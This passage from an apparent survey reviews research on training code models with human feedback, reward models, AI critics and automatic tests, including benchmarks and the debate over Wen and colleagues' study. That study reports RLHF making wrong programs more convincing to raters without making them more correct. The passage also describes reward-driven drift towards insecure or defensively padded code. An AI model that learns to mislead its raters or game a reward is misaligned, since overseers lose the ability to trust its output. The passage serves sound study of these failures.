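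The real training run did worse than the formula predicts. The formula gives at least a small gain in correctness on any problem that the model sometimes solves, and the fine-tuned model solved about a third of the APPS problems, so there was room for a larger gain than Wen and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the formula treats each problem separately, whereas a network may learn habits that earn the reward on hard problems and apply them to easy ones. The training did change the style of the model's wrong programs, which had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, making them harder to maintain.

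### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues present their results as a side effect of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that bugs in the training setup may have caused much of the effect. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in practice.

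Most of Chandna and colleagues' evidence concerns the other half of the paper, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The reward model wasn't given the stories, and the model in training was given so little of them that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. Chandna and colleagues reran the training for one of the two reward models in that half. They gave the full stories to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original it had stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation.

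For code, Chandna and colleagues inspected the setup but did no new training. They found that it cut off problem statements after 384 tokens, which removed part of the text in roughly 30% of cases (their summary says 35%). It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The limit on programs could have pushed the model towards dense code, which is harder for people to check. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on code.

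The original researchers replied that they had deliberately built flaws into the reward to simulate people who judge with limited time and information, and that they had never asked for or directly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. The point about limited time and information is a good one for code, because people do check programs with a few easy tests. The truncation argument is weaker, because a developer who noticed that almost a third of the problem statements were incomplete would presumably fix them before training.

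The control run is the best reason to think that truncation wasn't the main cause. It probably used the same token limits, yet the model became more correct. Truncation could still have made the effect larger, or the code denser.

A bigger limitation of this evidence about RLHF is that the code training used no human preference labels. People influenced the design of the reward and judged the finished programs, but the reward itself was automatic and based on two tests. Unlike that reward, human raters might have marked down tangled code, but they might also have rewarded length or reassuring comments.

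For code, the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Training against a check that agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other made the programs more convincing without making them noticeably more correct. RLHF on code has the same weakness to the extent that its raters check programs the same way.

### A critic for the raters

The control run suggests that a stronger signal would help. With human feedback, that means helping raters notice more errors. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). CriticGPT reads a question and a Python answer, quotes the parts of the answer it flags as faulty and explains why.

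To train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description, and could easily tell which critiques had caught the bug. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT with PPO. CriticGPT is therefore a product of RLHF, but its raters knew about at least one real bug in most of the code.

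When the model is in use, a search procedure generates 28 draft critiques and picks the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which include more real bugs and more invented ones.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about 50 minutes per review and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a review, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper plots these detection rates but does not state them in the text. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT.

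The researchers also trained classifiers to detect tampered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model can therefore score a program wrongly and still find its flaw when writing a review.

Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. They also preferred critiques by contractors who started from the model's draft over those by contractors who worked alone, 60% of the time. But a person had already noticed each of the ChatGPT bugs tested, so they are a poor test of how well the model finds bugs that raters overlook.

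The researchers came closer to testing that by running the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, though most of these were not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% figure covers only answers the critic had picked out as suspicious, and the 6% figure apparently does not, so the gap partly reflects that selection.

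### The price of invented bugs

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues call the rates "still quite high" but show them only in plots. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nonexistent bugs.

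McAleese and colleagues don't know what balance between finding and inventing bugs would be best for RLHF. A simple model gives some idea. Suppose that one of two programs has a bug and the other is sound. The critic finds the real bug with probability d, and independently invents a bug in each program with probability f. A rater who trusts the critic picks the program with no reported bug, and picks at random if both or neither have one. The rater then chooses the sound program with probability

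1/2 + d(1 − f)/2

The table shows three imaginary critics. The last column assumes that the sound program starts at 20% of the model's output and that β = 0.5.

| Real bugs found | Chance of an invented bug in each program | Raters who choose the sound program | Its share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 74% | 66% |
| 80% | 30% | 78% | 76% |
| 95% | 60% | 69% | 55% |

The critic that finds the most bugs is the least useful of the three because it so often reports a problem in both programs. Raters who check the comments would do better, since they can discard some false ones. The model also assumes that the invented problems are random. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could introduce consistent biases, which a reward model would learn.

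The critic also failed in the setting closest to the APPS experiment. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard competition problem passed the tests. Critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs this difficult, but only one critique for each solution, from an early version of the critic without the search procedure. They suspect this imbalance in computation explains the failure. A better critic might have helped the contractors, but the study provides no evidence that critics would have helped the students who judged the APPS programs.

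OpenAI also did not train a code-writing model on labels from assisted raters and compare it with one trained on ordinary labels. McAleese and colleagues say this would be the ideal test but was too expensive. They assume that raters who catch more bugs will produce a model that writes better code, which is plausible but unmeasured.

### Reviewers since 2025

Asking a general-purpose model for a review is not reliable enough to replace this kind of training. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan (2025) gave two models 492 AI-written pieces of code along with the problem descriptions. GPT-4o was right about whether the code worked in 68.5% of cases, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 63.9%. Newer models have replaced both, but Cihan's advice to keep a person involved fits the earlier finding that people can filter out a critic's false alarms.

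*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search the whole repository and run code, whereas CriticGPT reviewed one short answer at a time. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to review code this way. In tests with GPT-5, repository access and code execution helped the reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

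The reviewer is for working programmers, and its developers deliberately let it miss some bugs so that more of its comments would be right. They want it to report the findings that maximise

P(correct) × value of the fix − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In training, by contrast, they prefer automated checks that catch as many errors as possible, even if those checks raise more false alarms. They warn that using one checker for both purposes could make the code-writing model overly cautious or stylised, because the model would learn to write code that the checker accepts.

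*CRJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether AI judges can recognise review comments that sound plausible but are wrong, such as reports of invented bugs. Its developers had language models create the wrong comments by altering valid ones, for example by negating them or attaching them to a different part of the code. Human experts confirmed that each result was technically incorrect.

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day from outside the company. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but programmers can also act on mistaken comments, and the figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

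Trębacz and colleagues also compared the reviewer's comments on human-written changes with its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, which uses the same underlying model. Comments led to a change 53% of the time on human code and 46% of the time on Codex's. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But in a separate test on known bugs, it consistently found more in human code, and cutting its computing budget lowered its performance more on Codex's code. A model may be worse at finding the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, which are the ones a rater would most need it to find.

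## Reward models built to score code quality

Human raters overlook many bugs and most vulnerabilities, but labels for a reward model can also come from another model's ratings, from programmers' changes to existing code, or from running the two programs being compared. Strictly, only training on human ratings is RLHF. The other labels are still relevant to the ranking claim, because training on them shows whether a reward model can learn what good code is.

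*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) introduces a collection of more than 350,000 pairs of programs, a family of reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a benchmark of about 8,900 further pairs. All three cover five criteria: correctness, running time, memory use, security, and readability together with maintainability. The programs are in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby.

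### Preferences from the history of code

A little over a third of the training pairs come from commits, a source CodeFavor's developers had also used. Paul and colleagues searched public GitHub archives for commits that changed a single file. They had language models write search terms for each criterion, such as "memory leak" or "sql injection", and used the results to train small classifiers that found more commits of the same kind. They kept a commit only if it belonged to a merged pull request in a reasonably active repository and nobody had reverted it.

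Several large language models then checked that each change had one clear purpose and improved the property in question. Finally, a model wrote a request that the old and new files could both plausibly answer, and the new file became the preferred answer. The table lists the sources of all the pairs.

| Source of the pairs | Number of pairs | Why one program counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub commits | 126,586 | A programmer replaced the other program with it |
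| Code search data | 77,153 | It matches the request, and the other only resembles a match |
| Existing answers with added bugs | 54,969 | A language model put a bug in the other |
| Generated security fixes | 39,044 | It repairs a vulnerability in the other |
| Programming contests | More than 49,000 | It passes tests that the other fails, runs faster or uses less memory |

Training on commits isn't RLHF, because nobody compared two outputs of a model. A commit still reflects human judgement, and the programmer who made it usually knew the codebase far better than a hired rater would. The closest thing to RLHF data is in an earlier training stage, which used about 110,000 general pairs. At least 20,000 of those came from human votes and ratings, mostly of chat replies and StackExchange answers.

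### One model, five criteria

Like other reward models, Themis models output a single score, but the prompt can name the criterion. In training, 65% of the pairs came with instructions for a single criterion, 20% with a list of all the criteria and 15% with none. The same model can therefore give the joined SQL string a high score for readability and a low one for security.

The loss is the usual pairwise loss with two added terms. One trains the network to keep predicting the tokens of the preferred program, which is a small amount of imitation learning, and the other discourages extreme scores. Without these terms, the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 89.8% to 87.2%.

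Naming the criterion helped less than one might expect. The same model averaged 88.2% when the prompt listed all the criteria, and a version that never saw criteria averaged 87.9%. The benchmark may understate the benefit, because Paul and colleagues chose commits that improved one property, and such pairs rarely involve a trade-off between properties. They did not test pairs in which, for example, the faster program is harder to read.

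Such conflicts matter once the scores become a training reward, and a person still has to decide how much each criterion is worth. Suppose the parameterised query scores 2 points higher on security and the joined string scores 1 point higher on readability. Before training, the parameterised query makes up 20% of the output, and β = 0.5. By the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, rewarding security alone raises the parameterised query's share to 93%, rewarding the sum of the two scores raises it to 65%, and rewarding readability alone lowers it to 3%.

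### Accuracy on each criterion

The next table shows how often some of the reward models scored the better program higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Running time | Memory use | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 79.9% | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 55.3% |
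| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |

Athene, a general-purpose model, had the highest average score of the existing reward models, and none of the others beat its 67.1% on running time. AceCodeRM-32B, built for code, and Qwen2.5-Math-RM, built for maths, both scored near or below chance on everything except correctness.

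The best general reward models rank about three quarters of the readability and security pairs correctly, so Paul and colleagues are too harsh when they call existing models largely unusable for judging properties such as efficiency and security. Their assessment is fair for running time. The smallest Themis model has less than a hundredth of Athene's parameters but beats it on every criterion except correctness, so the older models probably lacked suitable training pairs rather than size.

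Many existing models judge even correctness less accurately on unfamiliar kinds of code. AceMath-72B-RM, another maths model, ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the bugs were in short HumanEval-style functions, but only 58% when the pairs were real bug fixes from GitHub.

Themis has an advantage on this benchmark because the same pipeline produced many of its training pairs and many of the test pairs. The researchers separated the two sets by date and repository, but language models approved the commits in both. The test, like the training data, therefore lacks improvements that such models can't recognise.

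The advantage matters most for readability, where 1,371 of the 1,499 test pairs came from the pipeline. Themis-RM-32B scored 90.2% on those and 59.4% on the other 128, which come from an older benchmark of maintainability fixes. WorldPM-72B, a general preference model, also scored 59.4% on the 128. The margin of error on so few pairs is about 8 points either way, so that score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The fixes may be small and hard to spot, but the evidence that Themis can judge readability in general is still much weaker than its overall readability score of 87.6% suggests.

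Tests from outside the pipeline give better support to the results for running time and security. Themis-RM-32B correctly ranked 86.3% of the 212 pairs in EvalPerf, which contain model-written programs that differ in speed, compared with 74.5% for Athene. EvalPerf is not among the listed training sources. On 173 security pairs from CodePrefBench, Themis-RM-32B scored 96.0%, far above the developers' score, but its training data contained tens of thousands of similar model-written repairs.

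### Transfer between criteria and languages

Paul and colleagues also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on pairs for one criterion at a time.

| Training pairs | Correctness | Running time | Memory use | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Running time only | 74.9% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 69.3% |
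| Memory use only | 70.0% | 67.8% | 83.7% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Readability only | 76.6% | 60.2% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 60.1% | 73.1% | 58.8% | 87.3% |
| All five | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

The 2021 correctness experiment left open whether learning to recognise working code also teaches a model about quality. The top row indicates that it does to some extent for security, but much less for readability and running time. Paul and colleagues suggest that some of this learning transfers because programmers often fix a bug and improve something else in the same change.

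A model trained on all five criteria judged each criterion more accurately than a model trained on that criterion alone. Accuracy on readability rose most, from 71.1% to 86.1%. The criteria may be related, so that learning about one helps with another. The full set also contains more pairs, which may have helped. But every commit pair compares an older file with a newer one, so a model could also gain accuracy on all the criteria by learning how later versions tend to look.

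Training on one programming language helps more with languages that have a similar type system. With 50,000 training pairs in Python alone, the model scored 83.4% on JavaScript but 69.5% on C#. Python and JavaScript check types only when a program runs, while C# and Java check them at compile time. With 50,000 pairs in Java, the model scored 78.5% on C#. Spreading 50,000 pairs over all eight languages gave the best average, 85.3%.

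### Reward against probability on secure code

These accuracies don't show that a reward model has learned more than how common a piece of code is, because Paul and colleagues did not compare their models with a language model's log-probabilities. Log-probabilities might do quite well on the commits, because the newer version of a file stays in the repository, and a corpus collected later probably contains it more often than the version it replaced.

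Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for security in *SecCodePRM*. Their reward model scores a program one block at a time, where a block is usually the code between two blank lines. The score r is the model's probability that the block is safe minus the probability that it is vulnerable, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

To train the reward model, Yu and colleagues compared vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. They labelled the changed blocks in the old version as vulnerable and every block in the repaired version as safe. Some of the underlying labels came from static analysers and some from human annotators. The researchers left out two datasets whose vulnerable examples were much longer than the safe ones, because a model could have scored well on them from length alone.

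When the model checks a program for vulnerabilities, it combines the block scores into a weighted average, where a block with score r_i has weight proportional to exp(−r_i/τ). A small τ puts most of the weight on the riskiest blocks. If nine blocks of a program score 0.9 and one scores −0.8, the plain average is 0.73, which looks safe, but the weighted average with τ = 0.5 is −0.41. This weighting suits security because one bad block can make an otherwise sound program exploitable.

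Two Qwen models each wrote 20 programs for every task in CWEval, a benchmark that checks whether a program works and whether it is secure. The researchers compared the results of choosing among these programs using the generator's own probability, QwenPRM (a reward model with no security training) or SecCodePRM.

| Model that wrote the programs | Basis of the choice | Program works | Program works and is secure |
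|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Probability | 56.81% | 32.65% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | QwenPRM | 57.14% | 38.66% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | SecCodePRM | 59.66% | 42.86% |
| Qwen, 30 billion parameters | Probability | 67.06% | 41.64% |
| Qwen, 30 billion parameters | QwenPRM | 73.11% | 47.90% |
| Qwen, 30 billion parameters | SecCodePRM | 78.15% | 54.62% |

For the smaller generator, SecCodePRM chose only slightly more working programs, but the share of working programs that were also secure rose from 57% to 72%. For the larger generator, that share rose from 62% to 70%, and about half of the total gain came from choosing more working programs. QwenPRM also did better than probability at choosing secure code, so part of the advantage doesn't depend on security labels.

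The baseline scores may not come from picking the most probable program, though. A method that picks one program per task must get a whole number of tasks right, and the percentages for both reward models fit whole numbers out of 119. The probability figures don't, but they do fit an average over all 20 programs for every task, which is what a random choice would score on average. If Yu and colleagues calculated them that way, the experiment shows that choosing by reward beats ordinary sampling, but not that it beats picking the most probable program.

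The conclusion would probably still hold, because the gaps here are 10 and 13 points, and log-probability was only slightly better than a random choice in Crupi and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment measured only correctness. Yu and colleagues also did not fine-tune the generator on secure code before using its probabilities. A model trained to imitate only the repaired functions might have narrowed the gaps.

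LiveCodeBench tests only whether programs work. Choosing code by SecCodePRM's reward instead of by probability raised the score on it by 1 point with a 7-billion-parameter generator and by 2 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. These small gains resemble the near-tie in the 2021 experiment. The larger gains on secure code fit the idea that a reward is most useful where programmers share an insecure habit.

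### Obvious failures and near misses

Any scorer will meet code unlike its training data. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) tested how much accuracy verifiers lose on such code. These verifiers are language models that reason in text about several programs and then pick the one that should be correct. The researchers had other models write solutions to contest problems, labelled the solutions by running them, and made lists of two to five programs in which exactly one passed every test.

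The researchers trained the verifiers by reinforcement learning on easy lists of programs written by weaker models, in which the wrong programs failed at least half of the tests. On new lists of the same kind, the best verifier, with 14 billion parameters, picked the correct program 88.0% of the time, compared with about 32% for guessing. It still scored 83.7% on programs written by stronger models. It also scored 83.7% when the researchers altered the programs in ways known to mislead AI judges, making wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse.

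The verifier's accuracy fell to 66.8% when the wrong programs were near misses that passed 70 to 90% of the tests, and a 7-billion-parameter version scored only 53.1%. This is a problem for training, because as a code model improves, more of its mistakes will presumably be near misses. Allowing longer reasoning in training helped. The larger verifier scored 54.6% on the same lists when the limit was 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384.

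Accuracy at detecting security flaws can vary just as much. SecCodePRM correctly classified 97% of functions in PrimeVul, a set of vulnerable and repaired code, but only 72% in SVEN, another such set, where guessing would give 50%. A single accuracy figure for a reward model may be a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular codebase.

### From a better scorer to a better writer

These three projects tested scorers but did not use the scores to train a code-writing model. Venkatkrishna and colleagues say this would have taken too much compute for them, because they would have had to train a separate model for each verifier they compared, and scoring each program takes about 300 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues got better programs by selecting among 20, but selection doesn't change what the generator writes by default.

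High accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee that a reward model can guide training. Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 solutions to each contest problem and measured how reliably the top ten included correct ones. For C++, Themis-RM-32B scored 97.7% and Athene scored 24.9%, although Athene ranked 87.7% of the benchmark's correctness pairs correctly. Ranking long lists is closer to what reinforcement learning requires, but this test covered only correctness.

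*CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) trained a code-writing model on quality judgements. The study gave each of 10,000 programming requests to four models drawn at random from a pool of 14. GPT-3.5 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on one of five criteria: following the instruction, explaining the code, efficiency, readability or style. The researchers then trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning and by DPO, using pairs of high-rated and low-rated answers. Because a model supplied the ratings, this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), not RLHF.

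With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the trained model's answers scored higher on all five criteria and beat those of larger open models, including the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama. The gains were smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, but the trained model still beat the larger CodeLlama models. So some of the improvement was probably specific to how GPT-3.5 scores answers.

The instructions for rating readability emphasize comments and documentation as well as the code itself. In one example, GPT-3.5 rated an answer 2 out of 5 for readability because the code was clear but the comments were minimal. The top-rated answer to the same request had comments explaining every critical stage of the algorithm. A model trained on such ratings may learn to write more comments without learning to write clearer code.

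Weyssow and colleagues also report a substantial improvement in pass@k on HumanEval and on HumanEval+, a version with many more tests. This result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. It suggests that training for readability and style need not make code less correct, at least in a small model from 2023. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had the highest average ratings in the pool, so many of the preferred answers came from them, and CodeLlama may have improved partly by imitating stronger models.

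## Training on tests: more working code, and what tests leave out

Developers can train a model to write correct code without human raters or reward models. Software runs each program the model writes against automatic tests and rewards the model if the program passes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such rewards the key driver of recent progress in models that reason through maths and programming problems. Much of a current model's ability to write working code may therefore come from training with tests rather than from human feedback.

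### Learning from failed attempts

In *RLEF* (2024), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.1 models on about 12,700 programming contest problems. The model writes a program, and software runs it on the public tests that come with the problem. If the program fails, the model sees the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The reward is 1 if the final program passes every test, public and private, and −1 if it fails any. Each response without valid code lowers the reward by 0.2, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, as in RLHF. The private tests are necessary because a model that has seen the expected outputs could copy them into its next program.

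The table shows the share of 165 new problems that the models solved. In the middle columns, the model submitted one program after at most three attempts. In the last two columns, it could submit ten programs chosen from 100 samples.

| Model | One submission, before training | One submission, after | Ten submissions, before | Ten submissions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 28.7% |
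| 70 billion parameters | 27.5% | 40.1% | 50.3% | 54.5% |

Most of the larger model's gain came from learning to use the error messages. When it made three independent attempts without seeing any errors, training raised its score only from 26.2% to 30.3%. The smaller model's score fell from 11.8% to 9.7% under the same conditions. Before training, both models often resubmitted the same faulty program. The trained models repaired far fewer programs when Gehring and colleagues gave them error messages from an unrelated problem.

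Imitation didn't produce the same gain. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on successful attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model, the larger one scored 27.2% and the smaller one 10.0%. These results support reinforcement learning more strongly than the 2021 experiment on ranking code supported preference models, but they aren't evidence about human feedback, since no person judged any of the programs. After reinforcement learning, the models' first attempts gave fewer wrong answers but ran out of time more often.

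### Why the pass@k curves cross

Yue and colleagues asked whether test-based training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct, before and after training. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds.

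For code, they tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained on 12,000 contest problems. They used LiveCodeBench and two sets of shorter problems, and also tested the 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench. They plot the results without giving numbers in the text, and say the curves closely match those for maths. For a block of about 50 problems, they list which ones the Qwen model solved at least once before and after training. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, with 19 in common, so the trained model lost four problems and gained one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen three times in eight, so the list illustrates the claim but adds little support for it.

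An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 5% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 29% | 50% |
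| 21 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

A user who takes the first answer would much prefer the trained model, but one who can draw 100 samples and test them all would prefer the base model, because it will probably solve both problems.

The formula for the ideal result of RLHF also applies when the reward comes from tests. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a passing program by exp(1/β), so the model's chance of passing doesn't fall on any problem. The fall from 2% to 0% must therefore come from differences between real training and this ideal.

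One likely cause is that a model learns little from problems it almost never solves. Many of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

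If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failed answer gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 85% of groups. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the network and can remove whatever produced the rare success.

Larger groups should help, since all 32 answers in a group would fail only 52% of the time. In a maths experiment by Yue and colleagues, groups of 32 raised pass@k slightly, but the starting model still scored higher when k was large. Another possible remedy is a curriculum that starts with problems the model sometimes solves and moves on to harder ones as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum can take models beyond the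 base model.

### How much the crossing proves

The evidence for a loss of range is mixed even within the paper by Yue and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 maths problems, once with each of six algorithms. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model solved 69.1% of a set of similar new problems, and the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. On another maths benchmark, the starting model scored 96.2% and the trained models scored between 96.4% and 97.4%. These differences are too small to show that training extended the model's range, but they don't show much of a loss either.

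The loss became clearer when training with GRPO continued for longer.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. The gap looks partly like overfitting to a small set of problems, which would be a fault of this training run and not necessarily of test-based rewards in general.

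RLEF's results also count against a general rule. Its trained models stayed ahead with 100 samples, though by less than with three attempts. The models could submit only ten of the programs, so this measure isn't quite pass@100. RLEF also lets a model respond to errors over several turns, which Yue and colleagues themselves suggest as a way past the limit. The large Anthropic models trained on conversational feedback also kept their advantage at 100 samples.

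A score of zero is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts. Conversely, Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually form a correct answer if k were astronomically large, so pass@k is informative only for a realistic number of samples.

Imitation did extend a model's range in one of their comparisons. A maths model trained to reproduce the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, clearly beat its base model across the whole pass@k curve. Copying a better source can teach a model solutions it would rarely or never have found by itself.

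These results don't settle whether test-trained models write better code than their corpus contains. A model can exceed its corpus by writing better code on average, without solving any new problems, and in the two-problem example training does make the average program far more likely to work. But the base model's 3.5% success rate doesn't measure how often code in the corpus works. Programmers may have published mostly working solutions to the same problems, which the base model fails to reproduce because the problems are hard. The rise to 45% therefore supports the claim that training makes models write better code, but showing that they exceed their corpus requires a comparison with human code. The code models that Yue and colleagues tested had also been fine-tuned before the test-based training began, so the starting models' curves don't show what a pure base model can do.

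### Working code in a defensive style

Some programmers who review model-written code think that training on tests has made it less readable. In their account, the original GPT-4 would answer a request for a standard graph search with a short, clear function that might not work. Models from 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, would write a much longer function that almost certainly works. It might check every input, remove harmless duplicates and include a branch for a shorter path that the algorithm could never find. The proposed explanation is that the model loses its reward if the code has a bug but loses little or nothing by adding a redundant check.

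This is an observation illustrated with examples, not a measurement. The evidence is also mixed, since o3 reportedly leaves out comments and sometimes deletes existing ones.

The explanation is plausible, but it needs an extra assumption. Suppose 80% of a model's programs are clean and half of those pass the tests, while the other 20% are defensive and 80% of those pass. Ideal training would favour passing programs equally in either style, so the defensive share could rise only to 29%, its share of the passing programs before training.

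Now suppose the model can choose its style but can't tell which of its programs contain bugs. Clean code scores 0.5 on average and defensive code scores 0.8. With β = 0.05, the 0.3 gap multiplies the odds of the defensive style by about 400, so 99% of the code becomes defensive. A bonus of 0.3 for clean code would cancel the effect. The tests are the same in both cases, so how much the style changes depends on whether the model can learn to write correct code in its original style.

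The training algorithm may also contribute. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, cites research in which GRPO lengthened responses, especially wrong ones. The standard formula divides each answer's effect by its length, so each token in a 400-token wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty of a token in a 100-token wrong answer. Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning also leads to longer code.

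### Database queries that pass every test

The evidence on security is better. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with PPO on tests, an automatic quality check, or both. One of their three benchmarks, SafeSQL, consists of database tasks in which a carelessly written program is open to SQL injection. The security check traces whether a user's input can reach the database without safeguards such as a parameterised query.

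Another benchmark, APPS+, uses algorithmic problems and checks maintainability with MyPy, which finds missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | SafeSQL: works | SafeSQL: passes security check | SafeSQL: both | APPS+: works | APPS+: passes type check | APPS+: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
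| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality check only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and quality check | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training on tests alone made more of the database programs work but made nearly all of them insecure, so the model became much worse for teams that need working, secure code. The same happened to the two smaller models, whose security scores fell from 54.1% to 4.7% and from 45.9% to 8.2%.

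The size of the fall is hard to explain. The tests don't check security, so a safe query and an unsafe one that both pass earn the same reward, and the ideal formula leaves their relative odds unchanged. The published percentages imply that before training, 50 of the larger model's 75 secure programs worked, compared with 5 of its 10 insecure ones, so insecure programs had no visible advantage. Insecure programs may have been easier to get right on the training problems, or the model may have drifted towards one style because nothing in the reward discouraged it. The security check also errs towards flagging code, so some rejected queries may have been safe.

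The model trained on both rewards wrote almost as many working database programs as the model trained only on tests, and all of them passed the security check. On APPS+, the two models solved the same share of problems. In one example, the smallest model at first misread the task and joined the user's input into the query. Later in training it wrote a parameterised query that was still wrong, and by the end its query was both safe and correct.

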